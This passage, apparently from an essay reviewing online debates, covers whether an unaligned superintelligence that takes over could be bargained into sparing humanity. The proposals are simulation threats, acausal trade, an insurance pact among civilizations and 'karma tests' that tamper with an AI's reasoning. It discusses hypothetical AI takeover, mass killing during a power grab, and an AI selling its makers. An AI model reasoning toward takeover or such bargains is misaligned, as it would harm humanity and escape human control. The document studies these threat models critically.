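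Matolcsi answered that rewarding the simulated AIs would take more resources than running the simulations, and that few AIs would want to outbid people for Earth. He accepted that the number of simulations doesn't matter to an AI that maximizes expected value if the total reward stays the same. Suppose people succeed in 10% of branches. In each of those branches, they could run one simulation and offer 1,000 planets, or run 100 simulations and offer ten planets in each. The AI's chance of being in a simulation is 10% in the first case and 92% in the second, but the ratio of its expected gain to its expected loss is the same.

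Matolcsi still preferred many simulations, in case the first AI to take over reasoned less carefully and dismissed a large but unlikely prize. Soares thought that if the plan needs the AI to reason badly in one particular way, making it do so would be about as hard as making it friendly. I think Matolcsi's argument is stronger, because using more simulations doesn't weaken the offer to an AI that reasons well. But an AI may also ignore simulators it has never seen, which Matolcsi considered a serious way for the plan to fail.

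Matolcsi had hoped for better terms from an AI that cares only about its own survival or its reward signal, since it has little use for an extra planet. Greenblatt replied that other civilizations would also make offers to the same AI, and this competition would increase what it could get in return until the better terms disappeared.

### Whether the payers could find us

Soares's main technical objection was that survivors can't tell which civilizations died. They can only imagine plausible ones, and nearly all of those may never have existed in any branch that matters. He compared their task to looking at a gas that fills a box and guessing an arrangement of particles that could have started out in one corner. Hardly any of the arrangements that look right could have started there. Every extra bit of uncertainty halves the share of the offered resources that reaches AIs that actually won,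 so with a thousand extra bits the offer is worthless.

Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as uncertain. It knows that its planet has a certain gravity and that its makers have two eyes, but it can't tell whether those details are more typical of real histories or of invented ones. If people succeed in half of all branches and run two simulations each time, there are two simulated AIs for every real one that wins. An AI that knows only this should think it is two-thirds likely to be in a simulation. Its other observations shouldn't change that estimate if they are equally likely in real and simulated worlds.

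When neither persuaded the other, Matolcsi offered a $100 bet that a panel of judges would decide. While they worked out the terms, Soares conceded that his argument was "straightforwardly incorrect". Writing statements for the judges had made them set out their assumptions, which showed that Soares had counted the uncertainty of the civilizations offering the trade but not the AI's. Most of the remaining disagreement depends on how often civilizations succeed and whether the successful ones make such trades, which debate can't establish.

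A commenter called dxu later objected that a real AI would expect most simulated worlds to look noticeably unlike physical reality. Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence would be hard in practice, but he no longer thought this mattered much. He argued that advanced civilizations could find real aliens who were about to build an unfriendly AI, hide nearby, and reward the AI if it spared its makers. These civilizations could just as well buy the aliens from the AI openly. Soares therefore thought the scheme amounted to an AI selling its makers to whoever lived nearby. Some buyers might be kind, but others might want people for strange purposes.

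### An insurance pact among evolved species

In the same discussion, Greenblatt proposed that a wider group could give AIs resources to spare the species they defeat. Before a species knows whether it can build AI safely, it has reason to join an insurance pact with all the others in its position. Those that succeed would give resources to the AIs that defeated the rest, but only on behalf of species that would have done the same. Each might set aside a thousandth of its resources. Nobody can sign such a pact, so every successful species would have to honour it because it would have wanted that policy beforehand, as an updateless agent does in the counterfactual mugging.

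Soares answered that nobody lets a lifelong smoker with a large tumour join an insurance pool against cancer. He argued that a competent species can see that it was never likely to fail as we might, so it would be helping us out of charity. Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined at age ten. He compared a species' competence to a digit of pi that it hasn't yet calculated, as in Wei Dai's puzzle about the staples maximizer. James Faville added that the friendly AI a species might build would join the pact, rather than the species itself. Such an AI could reason well even if its makers had been unlikely to succeed, so their incompetence needn't exclude it.

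This disagreement is about how much an agent should forget when it chooses a policy, and neither side has a rule for that. Soares thought that under a good decision theory he would pay whenever he considered what depended on his choice, without having to pretend ignorance. He rejected the idea that he would be paying because of an earlier commitment.

The pact also fails if all its members lose control of their universes. Greenblatt thought that even in bad cases more than 0.1% of comparable civilizations would keep control. If 0.1% do and each gives up a thousandth of its resources, every victorious AI can expect about a millionth of a universe, a hundred times Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay. If only one in 10 million keeps control, each AI can expect a hundredth of that estimate. Soares suspected that failures were very highly correlated, because it might be that no civilization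 like ours could solve the problem.

### Changing what the AI can prove

Discussion continued in 2025 and 2026 in posts that link to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. One, from May 2025, is titled *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?* Randomizing could help with correlated failure. If every civilization chooses the same plan and it fails, none is left to rescue the others, but if each picks at random from ten plans and one works, about a tenth survive. Another post, from February 2026, is titled *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* Matolcsi had hoped to get better terms from reward-seekers.

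*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak agents*, a post from April 2025, addresses the possibility that people lose in every branch. An AI that proved this would know that no human survivors could reward it. Matolcsi had already suggested that simulators could tamper with an AI's thinking so that it underestimated people's chances. A real AI that reached a low estimate would then have to consider whether someone had tampered with its thinking too.

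The karma test extends this doubt to logic. The simulators alter the AI's reasoning about who usually wins, then reward it if it was kind to weaker agents. A real AI can't rule out being in such a test, even if mathematics seems to prove that people always lose. The post presents this as insurance against a logical fact, since the AI gains if alignment turns out to be easy and people gain if it turns out to be hard.

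Matolcsi asked how the AI would know whom to please. The simulators might care about humans, octopuses or rocks, and an AI that distrusts its own logic has little basis for guessing. The author answered that it should be kind to every weaker agent, since there are about 10<sup>22</sup> stars to share. Matolcsi replied that so many things might then count as agents that there wouldn't be room for them all. The author also conceded that an AI can't imagine some alterations, such as a world where 2 + 2 = 5, because it has to use ordinary arithmetic to imagine anything.

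Matolcsi preferred to start by trading with branches that separated after the release of ChatGPT, where each side could guess the other's values fairly well. Those who reached an agreement could then trade with more distant branches, and eventually perhaps with logically impossible worlds. He thought the last step was worth trying at some point but might not work at all. Starting with nearby branches makes the partners easier to identify, but it doesn't protect people if they lose in all of those branches.

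### The ranking of outcomes since 2010

Soares and his critics now agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Both sides think that decision theory gives an unfriendly AI no reason to spare people unless it gains by doing so, and that anything offered in return has to come from places where someone kept control. Matolcsi and Greenblatt think a little natural kindness in the AI might also save people, but Matolcsi treats that as a separate argument. Matolcsi also warned that an AI rushing to seize power might kill a great many people before any bargain protected the rest.

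Matolcsi and Soares still disagree about what to tell the public. Matolcsi thinks his argument counts strongly against the claim that an unfriendly AI would be more than 80% likely to kill literally everyone. Soares accepts that aliens might buy our minds, but he doesn't think every warning needs to mention it. He compared leaving it out to advising people to wear seat belts without adding that, according to some theories, death is impossible.

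In 2010 Nesov argued that the prospect of trade made an unfriendly AI better than a catastrophe that leaves no superintelligence, though still much worse than a friendly AI. The later debate added an estimate of what an unfriendly AI would need in return for sparing humanity, a second group that might provide it, and several reasons the AI might not receive it. Habryka argued that trade only multiplies whatever people gain by solving alignment, so it doesn't change which outcomes are better. This is consistent with Nesov's warning against making an unfriendly AI more likely at the expense of a friendly one.

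Greenblatt, however, considered extinction from something like a pandemic preferable to an AI takeover. He thought other primates or their relatives would very likely evolve into another civilization, and he expected better things from that civilization than from the AI. Nesov had compared the AI with a future in which no superintelligence ever takes charge, but on Earth such an extinction might only delay a superintelligence taking charge.
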